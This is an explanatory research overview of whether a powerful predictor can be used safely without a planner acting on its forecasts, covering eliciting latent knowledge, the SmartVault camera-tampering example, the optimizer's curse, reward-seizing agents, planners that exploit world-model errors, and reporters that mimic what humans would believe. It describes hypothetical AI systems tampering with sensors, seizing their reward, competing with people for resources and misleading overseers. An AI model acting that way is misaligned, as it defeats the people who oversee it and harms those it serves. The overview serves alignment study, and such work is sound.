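# Can a powerful predictor be made into a safe and useful agent without acting directly on its predictions?

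## What is a predictor, and what counts as acting directly on its predictions?

In machine learning, a predictor is a model trained only to give accurate probabilities for what comes next in a stream of observations, given the observations so far. A large language model is a predictor of text, at least after the first stage of its training. A predictor takes no actions by itself, but anyone who has a good one can build an agent that searches over many possible actions, uses the predictor to predict the result of each, and carries out the action whose predicted result looks best. Many AI safety researchers regard such an agent as dangerous because an action can produce good sensor readings while its actual result is bad. They have therefore looked for other ways to use a predictor, and it is an open question whether any of these produces an agent that is both safe and useful.

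The problem in this form goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show, joined to a search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. They worried that the model might use facts in its predictions without reporting them, such as that somebody has tampered with the camera. They called such facts latent knowledge and asked how to train a model to report them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered the same model, assuming ARC's problem was unsolved. They agreed that planning with the model would then probably be unsafe, but asked whether another use could be safe without access to latent knowledge, and also competitive, meaning useful enough that developers would not choose something riskier instead.

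### Probabilities for observations

Formally, a predictor is a conditional probability distribution. For any record of past observations x, it assigns a probability P(y | x) to every possible continuation y. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how developers score these probabilities. They give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text and average the results. This average is called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69; at 0.05, it is 3.0.

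This way of scoring rewards only accuracy. Suppose "chocolate" is the right continuation in a share p of similar cases, and the model gives it probability q. The average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest exactly when q = p, so the model does worse on average if it overstates or understates its confidence.

### The camera, and the world behind it

A predictor has access to the world only through data that some process produces from it. Hubinger and colleagues call any such process a camera.

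Suppose a real camera watches a room with one lamp. At 8:59 p.m. there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. There is also a 5% chance, whether or not the lamp is on, that a prankster has taped a photograph of the lit room over the lens. At 9:00 a timer cuts the power. The frame from 8:59 shows a lit room. What will the frame from 9:01 show?

Before the frame came in, the probability that it would be lit was 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525. The photograph accounts for 0.05 of that, so given a lit frame, the chance of a photograph is 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%. The right forecast for 9:01 is therefore 90.5% for a dark frame and 9.5% for a lit one. This forecast covers only frames, and a model could memorise it for one room. But to forecast accurately across many rooms, the model needs something inside it that tracks lamps, timers and photographs. These are hidden states, meaning features of the world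 that the model does not observe and has to infer from what it does observe.

Later observations can also change the probabilities of earlier events. If the 9:01 frame turns out to be lit, the photograph becomes certain, and the earlier frame is no longer evidence about the lamp. The probability that the lamp was on at 8:59 then falls from 95% back to one half. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with buried treasure, which was very likely in Toronto yesterday if someone finds it there tomorrow.

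ARC described the procedure as inference in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables it has observed, computes a joint distribution over the others, and reads off the part that describes future video. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a real model to be so simple. They used the network as a test case because they thought a safety method that fails for a simple predictor is unlikely to work for a complicated one.

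For a language model, the camera is the process that turns events into training data. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing ends up online, a crawler collects part of it, and developers filter the result and split it into tokens. The lamp and the photograph also have counterparts. For example, the date on which somebody wrote a text is a hidden state that the model must estimate. Anything that could never have reached the training data is permanently inaccessible through the model, because none of the model's inputs or outputs correspond to it.

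Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a large language model could do without a picture of the world by imitating one writer at a time, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate environment in some detail and distant matters more coarsely. This argument concerns what good prediction requires, and doesn't establish what any particular network has learned. The alternative descriptions they list range from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent with aims of its own (whether training for prediction can produce goals is disputed). They also concede that someone who knows only that a model came out of prediction training can do nothing safely with it, since it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. Calling a trained model a predictor is therefore a hypothesis about how it behaves outside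 its training data, and the safety arguments for the various uses rely on that hypothesis.

### Conditioning

Conditioning a predictor means giving it some observations and asking what would go with them. People usually condition a language model with a prompt. If the prompt is the first half of a news report, the model returns a continuation sampled according to its probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues also count some further training as conditioning, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a penalty for straying from the original model's probabilities.

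A well-chosen condition can elicit a lot of information from a model. In the main example, the model is given an observation of a researcher starting a project and asked for an observation from a year later. An accurate answer has to reflect a year of research that no camera recorded. But it can be hard to foresee what the model will infer from a condition. If the condition is that Evan Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. A model with much more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might infer an earthquake.

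A predictor can also be conditioned only on what it takes as input. The lamp model can take a lit frame as a condition, but not the fact that the lamp is on. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what the camera shows an observation conditional. In this example, conditioning on the frame differs little from conditioning on the fact, because the chance that the lamp is off after a lit frame is only almost 5%. The difference can be much larger with text. A prompt that contains the words "New York Times" conditions on those words, which also appear on plenty of pages the newspaper never published. Training data with web addresses attached would allow a tighter condition, but an address is also an observation, and people can fake it or label it wrongly.

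Even when the observations are honest, a conditional forecast may not answer the decision-maker's question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may well be yes even if a Democratic win does no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could lead voters to choose the Democrats and then continue into 2027. One remedy that experts suggested to Alexander is to make many conditional forecasts that hold the other relevant factors fixed. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has yet studied how well it works.

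The discussion so far assumes that the predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can, and does not shape one prediction to make the next one easier. A language model could violate this assumption because its own words become the context for its later words. If it minimized its total penalty over a whole text, it could open every text with a multiplication table, which would make the rest very easy to predict. A predictor, as meant here, gives the multiplication table only as much probability as there is of the text opening that way. Hubinger and colleagues call this property "myopic". They infer that a pure predictor would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions, though it might predict an agent who would.

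### Acting directly on predictions

ARC's hypothetical system has three parts. A predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and gives probabilities for what the camera will show afterwards. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to reproduce their ratings. A planner searches through candidate action sequences and executes the sequence a with the highest expected rating, Σ P(o | past, a) × S(o), where S(o) is the rating of footage o and the sum runs over all possible footage.

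Acting directly on predictions means carrying out whichever action scores highest in this way. The formula doesn't include the true state of the world, so taping a photograph over the lens can score as well as switching on the lamp (ARC's own example is a diamond in a vault). Nobody has to understand the highest-scoring action, either. ARC assumed that people could follow some of the simpler action sequences but that many would be far too complicated, so people could judge those only by the predicted footage. Someone who reads a forecast for two policies, understands both policies, and picks one partly for reasons other than the forecast is using a predictor without acting directly on its predictions in this sense.

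The other proposals change different parts of the arrangement. One keeps the planner but trains the model to answer questions about its latent knowledge, such as whether the lamp is really on. Another uses the predictor to forecast useful work by people, such as the paper a good researcher would finish next year. People could also make the decisions themselves and treat the forecasts as advice. In a guardrail design, another system proposes actions and the predictor only blocks those whose predicted chance of harm is too high. Finally, an agent could do whatever a trusted person would most likely do in its place, according to the predictor.

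### Predictors in 2026

This question matters in practice because developers still build predictors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence of a "compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" trained on a very large body of data. The two words are interchangeable because the better you can predict a text, the fewer bits you need to store it. Developers call this training stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

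Base models are also improving quickly. Pachocki's post reported the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of the company's own code held out from training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

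The significance of the bend is less clear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and shouldn't be extended far into the future. Under either explanation, the models did get better at prediction.

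After pretraining, developers use reward to further train the models that people actually use. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's curve, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later training. A deployed assistant is thus a predictor that its developers have trained to act, and Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 whether their framework still fits such a model.

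AI systems now forecast real events about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus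 contest, where the professionals make new forecasts each season.

The bots in these contests are more than bare predictors. The leading system on ForecastBench, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Most of the contest questions are simply about what will happen, whereas anyone choosing between actions has to ask conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test around late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

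## Why is it unsafe to pick the action with the best predicted outcome?

Acting directly on predictions is unsafe because the planner searches for a high score, and a plan can score highly without having a good outcome. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such a plan.

### The diamond vault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building is full of sensors and machinery that could stop even a sophisticated robbery if somebody operated it correctly. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the machinery, and so builds an AI to do it.

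This AI acts directly on its predictions by carrying out the sequence of actions whose predicted footage a model of human raters scores highest. If that sequence is simple, such as shutting a door in front of a burglar, the owner can follow what happens and the footage accurately shows it.

A sequence of actions too complicated to follow might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal. Another might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera, as Hubinger and colleagues illustrate. In both cases, the predicted video shows a diamond on the pedestal, and the raters approve of it.

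The predictor was right about the footage, and it could hardly have been without taking the screen into account. The raters also correctly judged what they saw. The planner only compares numbers, so it needs no intent to deceive.

The chance that the planner picks a plan that tampers with the camera depends on how many plans it tries. Suppose that one plan in a million tampers with the camera, and that thieves always get the diamond under such a plan. Plans that leave the camera alone score 0.9, because real locks sometimes fail and the footage then shows an empty pedestal. Tampering plans score 0.999, because a picture of a diamond looks the same whatever happens in the room. If the planner draws N plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, it picks a tampering plan with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

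| Plans searched | Chance of finding a tampering plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Chance that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.901 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 33% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 0.004% |

Protecting a real diamond is difficult and sometimes fails, while showing a picture of one is easy, so tampering plans tend to score higher. A tampering plan that scored 0.901 would win as reliably as one with a much larger advantage. If tampering plans tied with the honest plans at exactly 0.9, a planner that broke ties at random would pick one only about once in a million decisions. Practical planners concentrate on whatever has scored well so far, so they can find a rare tampering plan in far fewer tries than random drawing would need. An owner who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement.

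### The optimizer's curse

The vault is an extreme case of a problem that arises whenever people choose by an imperfect score. Suppose ten plans all have a true value of 0.5, and each score is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten will be 0.6 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The top-scoring plan will therefore almost always turn out 0.1 worse than its score, because choosing the highest score favors plans whose scores are too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

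If the plans also differ in true value, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances v and e. A plan that scores d above the average then has an expected true value d × v/(v + e) above the average, so with equal variances, half of the lead is real. The winner is still worse than its score suggests, but a longer search finds a better plan on average.

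More search does harm when very large errors are more common than very large true values. The true value has a ceiling because no plan can do better than keep the diamond safe. Any score higher than a plan could earn by actually doing that must come from error, and once the search reaches such scores, searching further makes the outcome worse. The curse alone therefore doesn't prove that a strong planner is dangerous, since the danger depends on whether plans with very large errors exist and whether the search can reach them.

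### Smiling faces

A dispute about smiling faces shows two different ways such errors arise. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column, proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. The more powerful machines would learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions to guide their behaviour. This is very close to the SmartVault, with happy people in place of the diamond. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned that a machine maximising average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

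Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in 2003 that a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. The machine would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this describes a crude reflex, whereas an intelligent mind plans with a model of the world. Such a mind would come to equate happiness with a loving family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. As an example, Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

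Three years later Yudkowsky asked, in a draft book chapter, whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called the assumptions contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard added in a message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions more accurately than people do.

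In a reply with the same title, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the AI is its code, so it can't look the code over and reject it for doing the wrong thing. During training, the AI can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels them as "not a smile". By the time it can, people's frowns count for little against the vast number of molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky seems right that intelligence alone doesn't solve this. A system can represent that a figure is not a person and still give it a high score, if that is the scoring rule it ended up with. In a small-scale demonstration, Tian, Wen and Li (2026, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*) adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a standard image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Researchers call an input like this an adversarial example. The result doesn't refute Hibbard, who was talking about a much better recogniser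 than any that exists today, but it shows that a network can look like a good cat detector on photographs and still fail on inputs found by a search.

The mannequins and the drug need different remedies. The mannequins cause the detector to register happy people where there are none. With the drug, the detector may be entirely correct that people are smiling and elated, but Hibbard never wanted a drugged population. If the predictor's output included all its information about events off camera, it would expose the mannequins. It would also correctly show that the drugged people feel wonderful, so a planner that maximizes how people feel would still choose the drug. A plan that protects the diamond in the vault by gassing everyone who comes near the building has the same problem as the drug, because the footage would correctly show the diamond in place.

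Hibbard eventually conceded an error of this sort. According to *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, withdrew the original design in favour of a newer one, and called the smiley-face argument moot.

### Would a learning agent seize its own reward?

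Hibbard's machine has its measure of success built in, but other agents learn their goals from feedback. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would take control of the feedback instead of working out what people meant.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly rates how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so only the camera hypothesis still fits the data, and the agent gets the most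 reward by controlling what the camera sees.

The agent is dangerous because it would never have done enough. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the paper, explains that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

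In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
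4. Testing is cheap.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for taking control of the reward would succeed, even a plan that requires taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen names cases where these assumptions fail. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis that involves a planet, a computer and a simulated board, so the third assumption is false. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would use a large share of them on the experiment, which undermines the fourth. Cohen has also designed an agent that deliberately violates the second. The interviewers suggested doing the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction would have to reach the agent through some signal, so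 "whatever the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" would still fit the data. But each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could rule it out.

A more basic objection is that trained agents don't aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes a network so that it does more of whatever preceded the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot acquires habits that concern rubbish. If it later learns that the button causes the training, it still has no particular reason to press the button, and doing so would train it to collect less rubbish. Turner adds that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals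 that aim at it.

Cohen replied in the interview that it helps to drop the word "reward". An agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what to aim for. The agent could interfere with that observation whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get it.

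This disagreement matters a lot for agents trained by reward, but much less for a planner joined to a predictor. Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world, and Turner agrees that AIXI, an idealised agent that is by definition a reward maximizer, would seize its reward. The vault's planner is closer to AIXI, because it scores each predicted future and picks the action with the highest score. Its failure requires fewer assumptions than that of Cohen's agent, because its designers defined the score by the footage, so it doesn't have to form hypotheses about the score or test them with a piece of paper. The fifth and sixth assumptions still matter for whether it could take over the world, but it can lose the diamond without them.

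Designers could define the score differently. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent should judge every predicted future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. The vault's planner already works this way if its rating model stays fixed during the search. But it still chooses a plan to cover the camera, because the current rating model gives the resulting footage a high score.

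In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx suggests that a reward signal is evidence of value, much as what reaches the eye is evidence of how far away an object is. A manufactured reward would then be like an optical illusion, and an agent that recognised it as one would have no reason to produce it. This is an appealing explanation of why people mostly don't live for artificial pleasure. But to build such an agent, designers would have to settle what its reward is evidence of, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can settle this for the agent.

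### Planners and learned world models

The arguments so far mostly assume that the predictor predicts the footage correctly. Real predictors also make ordinary mistakes, and a planner can exploit those too. This is the part of the problem that researchers have measured, mostly with world models, which predict what will follow from an agent's actions. Many of them predict a compressed description of the image instead of the image itself.

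Tian and colleagues tested several published world models. In their main task, called Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach another room. The planner starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to the goal, draws 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan to see how the extra search changed the real result.

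Over the 30 rounds, the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The real success rate on 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the researchers extended the search to 60. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. In all 61 of these cases where the researchers could compare the failing plan with the earlier successful one, the world model gave the failing plan the better score.

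The researchers traced most of this to a fault in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model learned from both and underestimated how far the agent would move, so the planner chose actions that were too large. With corrected records, the success rate after 30 rounds was 82%. The usual test of the model's accuracy had not revealed the fault.

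They also measured what fraction of the difference in predicted score between two candidate plans was real, which is roughly the ratio v/(v + e) from the optimizer's curse. It fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20, as one would expect if the remaining candidates become more alike in true quality while the prediction errors remain.

The world model's scores barely distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked. Tian and colleagues found that the model scored a random failing plan as worse than a random working one 51% of the time on Wall and 55% of the time on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Guessing would give 50%. Limiting the planner to actions of a normal size helped on Wall but not on the cube task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

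A more successful repair used a small network to infer which actions would have led to the predicted states. The planner then lowered the score of any plan whose actions didn't match the inferred ones, which raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. This works because the bad plans depend on a false prediction. Neither this check nor better training data would catch a plan to put a screen in front of the vault's camera, because that plan depends on a true prediction.

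According to *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), these errors survive in a model that predicts well because training rewards accuracy about futures that were observed, whereas planning requires correctly ranking many futures that never happen. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add that the search keeps returning to sequences whose outcomes the model overrates, however rare those sequences are in the training data.

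The same thing happens when developers train a robot's behaviour inside a world model. In several runs of *PlayWorld* (2026), robots partly learned actions that earned a high reward in the model but were useless or nonsensical in reality. This could lower real success while the predicted results improved. But *PlayWorld* also reports that training in an imperfect model could still produce real gains. *WoVR* (2026) reports that realistic-looking but physically wrong video gave false signals of success, and that real robots performed better after developers restricted how the training used the model.

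There is also a fair amount of contrary evidence. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) compared the planners that come with published models to an improved planner with the same model, score and computing budget. The improved planner succeeded more often in all nine settings, so much of what looks like model error is poor search.

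Two other papers compared predicted returns (total reward over time) with real ones. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predictions were too high by about 2 points, rising to about 2.5 with longer plans. The authors expected some overestimation because of how they had trained the model's value estimates. A planner that used gradients, which show how small changes to a plan would affect its score, exploited the model no more than random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and real returns on a simple balancing task. The authors suggest the differences were small because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

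Replanning also helped on Wall. When Tian and colleagues used the published procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, the unmodified planner solved 88% of the problems by its second plan. Replanning can help in a simulated room because the agent sees where it actually ended up. It would not help in the vault, because the agent would look again through the same camera with the screen still in front of it.

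A planner can also fail when its predictions are good but its score is wrong. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a world model that was still quite accurate 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looked. The planner scored plans by the distance to the goal in the model's compressed description. This measured distance stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and began to fall beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal could improve its score by moving further away. Singh got better plans from a score learned from how far apart in time two frames were, because that score treated the wall between two areas as an obstacle. But on another version of the model, planning with the learned score solved only 34% of problems, compared with 70% for a simpler score.

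### More sensors, weaker search, readable plans

The most obvious reply to the vault example is to install more cameras, which can help enormously if they fail independently. If one plan in a million defeats each of two independent cameras, only one in a trillion defeats both, and a search over 10 million plans would find such a plan once in 100,000 searches. Real cameras are rarely so independent. If both feed the same recorder, one plan that replaces the recording defeats them together, and a guided search may well find it. Christiano and colleagues think that setting up many sensors is sensible, but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against sufficiently complicated plans. They also dislike the idea of having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Extra cameras also wouldn't help with the euphoria drug.

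Another reply is to search less. In the worked example, a planner that tries only 100 plans picks a tampering one once in 10,000 decisions on average. This is much safer, but a system that makes 10,000 decisions still has a 63% chance of tampering at least once. Tian and colleagues tested a version of this by stopping the planner at a round they had chosen on separate practice problems. Success after a single search rose from 39% to 56% on Wall and from 64% to 68% with the cube, and stayed at 77% on a third task. They could choose the right round only because a simulator showed which plans had really worked. The vault's owner has only the footage, which keeps looking better as the search goes on. Other limits on search keep the agent close to what people would do, and don't require the owner to find a stopping point this way.

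The owner could also refuse any plan that people don't understand. This would handle both of Yudkowsky's examples, since reviewers who understand a plan to drug everyone can reject it whatever the footage shows. But reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and the search will then select for their mistakes. Suppose they catch 99 of every 100 tampering plans, independently, and the planner offers its next-best plan after each refusal. If a search over 10 million plans contains about ten tampering plans, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one gets past the reviewers. A search over a billion plans would contain about a thousand, and at least one would almost certainly get through. Review therefore works best with a modest search, but limiting the search gives up much of the benefit of a powerful planner.

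Christiano and colleagues accept that developers could avoid the risk by not using plans they can't understand. But they worry that such plans may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build a system that uses them, even at considerable risk. So they kept the planner and looked for a way to make the predictor report the tampering. Their worry is a forecast about what developers will do, and a group that controlled its own system could still decline to use such plans.

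## Could we ask the predictor what is really happening?

The planner fails in the vault because the raters see only predicted footage. Suppose they could also ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and could trust the answer. They would rate a plan low whenever the answer was no, so the planner would gain nothing by tampering with the camera. The raters wouldn't have to understand how a plan fools the camera, so the owner could still use plans too complicated for people to follow.

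The predictor probably contains the information needed to tell us what is really happening. Christiano and colleagues argue that its internal variables must reflect tampering in some form for it to forecast faked footage correctly. This assumes a good predictor, since a crude model that always forecasts a diamond will also be right about faked footage without representing anything about fakes.

Honest answers would help with the euphoria drug too, but only if a rater thought to ask whether anybody had drugged the smiling people.

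### Two reporters with the same training loss

The simplest way to get answers is to give the predictor's network a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. The reporter shares the part of the network that works out what is going on, and answers questions in ordinary language. To train it, the developers let a weak AI run the vault's machinery, so that people can follow everything that happens. People answer questions about these situations, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Some situations include tampering, but only of an obvious kind. The developers then hope the reporter will still answer honestly about situations that people can't follow.

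Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, the predictor may have no variable for the diamond's location but may track what is at each point in space. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it is in the vault. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

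| What happens | Answer people give to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door shuts in front of the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind flawless fake footage | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Developers can train only on cases like the first three, where people give reliable answers. Both reporters answer those correctly, so the loss doesn't favor either one. If a few flawless fakes get into the training data with the wrong label, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it repeats the mistake while the direct translator's correct answers are counted as errors. If the reporter is a human simulator, the planner can again get a top rating for any tampering that people can't detect.

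Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would find the human simulator. The direct translator might well be simpler, because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's variables move further from human concepts. A predictor that represented everything as atoms would need a long definition of "diamond", while the model of human reasoning would stay the same size. A training method that favours simple reporters could therefore work on today's networks and fail on networks whose variables are further from human concepts.

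### Letting the operator supply the answers

One attempted fix is to get the training answers from someone who knows more than an onlooker. A trusted person operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to fake the footage. An onlooker thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks for signs of those, finds none and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates this onlooker now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so training on this example favors the direct translator.

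But training equally favors a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker, one who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter finds flaw 9 and answers correctly. It can do the same throughout the training data, because the operator can only exploit flaws that a person can think of. If the operator does something so clever that even the predictor misses it, the direct translator also answers wrongly. The two reporters therefore have the same loss again.

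Suppose the planner now runs the vault and finds a sequence of actions that corrupts the camera's memory, using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The thorough onlooker checks for all hundred flaws and finds none, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. But the predictor used the fact about transistors to forecast the footage, so a direct translator would have reported the theft.

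AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues make a similar objection, that the predictor could still know more than the operator for the same computing budget. Training a network may discover some facts with far less computation than any process that explains them to people. Adding sensors has the same problem. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) considers showing the labellers readings from extra sensors that the predictor never has to predict. The reporter might infer that those sensors exist, estimate their readings, and simulate a person who has seen all the readings.

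A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), varies the quality of oversight during training so that developers can ask the deployed model for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The two-reporter problem seems to apply here too. A model extrapolating from careless evaluators to careful ones could treat the ideal evaluator as the most careful possible viewer of the footage, who still wouldn't know about the transistors.

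These counterexamples show what could happen but give little evidence of how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, because they fear that a method that works at human level might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to replace it. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could pass this test. Some designs may not need such a method. Yoshua Bengio and the organisation LawZero, for instance, claim that their Scientist AI requires solving only part of the problem. If a method only has to work on the networks developers actually train, whether it does is largely an experimental question.

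### Ordinary footage with an unusual cause

The owner might not need a translation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen for the usual reason. The developers start with trusted situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces the forecast in those situations. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen in a new situation, they test whether the same explanation still applies.

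Suppose the explanation is that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but only because the fake looks like the diamond. The explanation no longer fits, because the original atoms have moved. The developers could flag this case without knowing which of the network's variables stand for diamonds or robbers.

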